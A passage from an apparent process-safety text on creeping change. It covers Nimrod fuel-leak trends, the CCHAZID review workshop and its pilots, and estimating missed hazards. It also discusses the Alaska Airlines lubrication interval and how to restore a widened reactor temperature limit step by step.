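Each measure needs a fixed starting point, because changes from one year to the next can be too small to notice. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak or overflow, and 14 people died. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) reports that fuel leaks on Nimrods had risen fourfold since 1983, to about 40 a year, and that nobody had analyzed the trend. A fourfold rise over 23 years averages about 6% a year, or less than one extra leak in the first year. A yearly count of 10 would vary by about 3 through chance alone, so the rise would have been clear from a comparison with 1983 but rarely from a comparison with the previous year.

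Trends also need to give early warning. *Benefits of data management and data trending* summarizes inspections of aging North Sea installations by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The inspectors found that companies could make better use of trends and had not identified suitable leading indicators. A measurement of equipment's current condition is a lagging indicator for someone deciding how long it can stay in service. For the reactor, hours of bypass give earlier warning than a trip at 415 °C.

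### Creeping-change reviews

A register contains only the changes somebody wrote down. Goff and colleagues show a photograph of a scaffolding pole directly in front of a fire-protection nozzle on an offshore installation. The pole disabled the nozzle as effectively as a bypass, but it would not appear in any list of settings.

The UK offshore industry calls this kind of problem creeping change. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) defines it as small changes that are gradual, unseen and unplanned but can add up to a significant one. Inspectors from the regulator, HSE, had found too few systems for dealing with it. HSE's laboratory then developed a review method for the Energy Institute, a professional body.

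The review is a workshop that usually takes one day. Engineers, managers, operators and maintenance staff go through a list of keywords about equipment, the process, the workforce and aging. For each keyword, they discuss what has changed, what could go wrong as a result and who will deal with it. Updating a full hazard study takes days or weeks, so the workshop serves as a quick screen and does not replace that update.

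*Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes pilots of the method at a gas-fired power station, a gas terminal and an offshore gas storage site. At the power station, an aging steam system had developed problems because operating changes meant staff used it more often than its designers intended. The workshop found fewer issues at the terminal, which had recently updated its hazard study, but they included problems created by fixes for other problems. Across the three sites, the groups found a safety study that had stalled when the person doing it changed jobs, and a need for rules on overriding trips.

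The organizers dropped numerical risk scores after two pilots because the scores added little. They recommend a chair who isn't directly involved in the site and a promise that nobody will suffer for raising an uncomfortable issue. Both recommendations suit a review of limits, since the people who know about a workaround are often the ones who use it.

The newest version of the method would miss the reactor's five steps. Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*, describe how the energy company E.ON adapted the method with HSE. The group did not discuss a change further if it had gone through management of change, because it assumed the earlier review had dealt with the risk. It also looked back only five years, because people could remember that far reliably. In January 2000, such a review at Alaska Airlines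 would have reached back only to the 1996 extensions, and would have skipped them because they had been approved. But the Energy Institute's list of creeping changes includes many approved changes whose interaction is unclear, so a company can close the gap by bringing the register to the workshop.

There is little evidence that these reviews work. The pilots show that a day's discussion turns up problems people had overlooked. Holroyd and colleagues report clearer priorities, better communication between departments and a more questioning attitude, but their report covers one pilot site and includes no measurements. Neither paper estimates how many problems the workshops missed or examines whether risk fell afterwards.

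A company could roughly estimate how many problems a review misses by having two groups review the same site separately. Suppose one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's 12, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which puts the total near 20. Together the groups found 16, so they missed about 4. The true total is probably higher, because a problem that is hard for one group to see is usually hard for the other.

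E.ON plans a review every five years and uses an annual questionnaire to decide whether a site needs one sooner. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)* also gives five years as the interval for repeating an offshore hazard study, and inspectors treat a missing repeat as a matter of concern. A limit that moves every year could go through all five of the reactor's steps between two reviews, so the register needs its own trigger for a review.

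### Restoring a limit that the budget depends on

By the time the reactor's limit reaches 410 °C, the plant has budgeted for the extra $7.0 million a year and the sales department has sold the extra 10 tonnes an hour. Going back to 400 °C would cause a definite loss in next year's accounts. The $3.5 million in avoided accident costs would not appear there, because in most years there would have been no accident.

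The manager can return to the original limit in stages. Since the last step added the most risk, lowering the limit from 410 to 408 °C removes about half of the added risk while giving up a fifth of the gain. Lowering it to 406 °C removes three quarters of the added risk while giving up two fifths of the gain. If the sales contracts have six months to run, staying at 410 °C until they end adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident, compared with about 0.2 points at 406 °C. The manager can weigh that difference against the penalty for delivering less.

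The first change is to end any bypass of the trip, because that restores protection without reducing output. The controller limit comes next and the alarm last. If the alarm were set to 405 °C before the controller limit changed, it would sound continuously while the controller held the reactor at 406 °C.

Somebody should recalculate the cost of tightening a limit before arguing about it. If the compressor can now handle only 106 tonnes an hour, the temperature limit has a shadow price of zero above 406 °C, and the last 4 degrees cost nothing to give up. Alaska Airlines seems to have saved little by lengthening the interval for lubricating the jackscrew from 500 to 2,550 flight hours. At the airline's 1996 flying rate, the change saved about six lubrications per plane each year. Boeing estimated that each took about 4.5 person-hours, so a fleet of 34 saved roughly 940 person-hours a year,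 about half of one mechanic's working year, not counting the time planes spent out of service. After the crash, the FAA ordered all operators to lubricate every 650 hours and check end play every 2,000. Because the order covered everyone, no airline lost ground to a competitor by complying.

A company can make it easier to reverse a widened limit later by budgeting for production at the original limit and treating any extra output as a surplus. The finance department may object that this understates likely income. A reasonable compromise is to budget for the gain only until the approval for the wider limit expires.

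The company also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. The NTSB asked the FAA to find every critical maintenance interval that had grown without adequate engineering justification and to require changes to it. Under a similar rule, the reactor would return to 400 °C unless someone could justify the whole 10-degree increase in a single request, with a hazard study that starts from the original margin. The study might support 406 °C, or even 410 °C if the plant had since installed better protection. The register would then include the reason for the new value and still show that the limit began at 400 °C.
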